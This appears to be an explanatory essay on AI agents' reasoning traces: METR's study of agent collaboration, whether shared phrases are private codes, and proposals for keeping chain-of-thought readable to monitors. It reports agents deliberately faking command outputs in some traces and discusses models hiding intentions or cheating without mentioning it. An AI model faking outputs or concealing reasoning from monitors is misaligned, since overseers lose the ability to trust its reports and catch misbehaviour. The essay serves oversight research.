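OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty raw passages of the agents' reasoning in the published report, so METR paraphrased many others and marked the parts it was unsure about. Readers who use those paraphrases to judge the agents' English are therefore partly judging METR's writing.

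Even so, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the traces, Infobae reports. In his own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) praises OpenAI's sharing of raw reasoning as a precedent for independent investigation.

### Phrases that agents share

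In September 2026 the Guardian reported on phrases shared by agents in simulated towns built by the laboratory Emergence. Such stories recall the 2017 coverage of Facebook's chatbots and raise the question of what a shared phrase is evidence of.

An observation of this kind can show that the agents used a phrase and that it became more common, but showing that living together caused this requires a comparison, because copies of one model tend to choose the same words. In the tangram game, GPT-5 agents that had never met shared as much wording as agents that had played together. For a fair comparison, researchers could run several towns with the same model and starting instructions, and check whether a phrase spreads within one town but not in the others. A second set of towns, in which the agents couldn't read one another's messages, would show how much of the vocabulary appears without any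 contact. Even then, a phrase that had spread might mean just what it seems to mean, so a newcomer test would still be needed to check whether it had a private meaning.

The Hugging Face records show how easily one can mistake parallel invention for imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, annoyed by the long list of messages, came up with the same idea. METR believes this second agent hadn't copied the first. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another's new mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. The reasoning traces made it possible to distinguish invention from copying, whereas someone with only the messages might have concluded that the idea was spreading from the start.

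GibberLink is a different case, although people often mention it in the same discussions. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it at a London hackathon in February 2025. In the demonstration, two voice agents on a phone call detect that both are machines and switch from speech to rapid chirps. Starkov and Pidkuiko had told the agents when to switch, and the agents didn't invent the chirps, which came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound and back. A person can't follow the call by ear, but anyone with ggwave can recover the exact words, so the call is easier to check than a clear-sounding sentence such as "The customer was polite".

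Users more often complain about shorthand, such as "Claudish", in text meant for them, which is a milder problem. Because these users are the intended readers, their complaints are good evidence that the text is hard to read, but weak evidence that it is in a private code. If an outsider can rewrite "Merge is owner-gated" as a plain sentence, its meaning can be worked out from the text.

### Keeping traces readable

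In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and institutes explain why reasoning traces are worth protecting. Training usually doesn't supervise the trace directly, so the trace may contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the trace and flag a suspicious response, which the developer can block, replace with something safer or examine more closely.

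Korbak and colleagues don't regard this as a complete solution, because traces are incomplete records of how a model reaches its answers. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI took the first two steps in its section on Astra, but measuring and publishing the decline in monitorability did not stop it from releasing the model.

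Many researchers also want developers to avoid grading traces for signs of misbehaviour, in case models learn to leave the signs out. OpenAI accidentally graded some traces during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have harmed monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

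Training for clarity may be safer than training against bad content. A developer could add a phase that rewards only legible reasoning, so that the model never has to trade clarity against success at a task. The developer could also rewrite awkward passages in plain English before the model trains on them, which might stop shorthand from building up. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding traces that a weaker model can continue. When they accounted for accuracy, they found that three existing reward models barely rewarded this.

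The first objection is cost. In one study, longer traces tended to be more helpful to weaker readers (correlation 0.68). Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens per trace, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning model averaged 5,716 and ranked second for helpfulness. A company that pays for every token has a reason to prefer shorter traces. Reading them is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, roughly $300 per trace, and still couldn't check most of the analysis by hand. A developer with a limited budget could run cheap automated checks on everything and have people read only a random sample and the most consequential decisions.

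The second objection is more serious, because money alone can't resolve it. Making traces easier to read deals with the first condition but does little about the third. If a model cheats without mentioning it, a clearer style won't reveal the cheating to the overseer. The record of events can also be wrong. In at least 7% of METR's traces, agents had deliberately faked the output of some commands, though the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

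A developer who trains for readability should therefore repeat the tests that change the stated reason, reword the text or remove it. If the traces become clearer but the model's decisions depend on them less, they are worse evidence of how the model decides. OpenAI is also looking into methods that don't depend on written reasoning, such as monitoring a model's internal activations. These could help when there is no text, but they bring back the problem of translation, because somebody still has to check that the description of an internal state is true.
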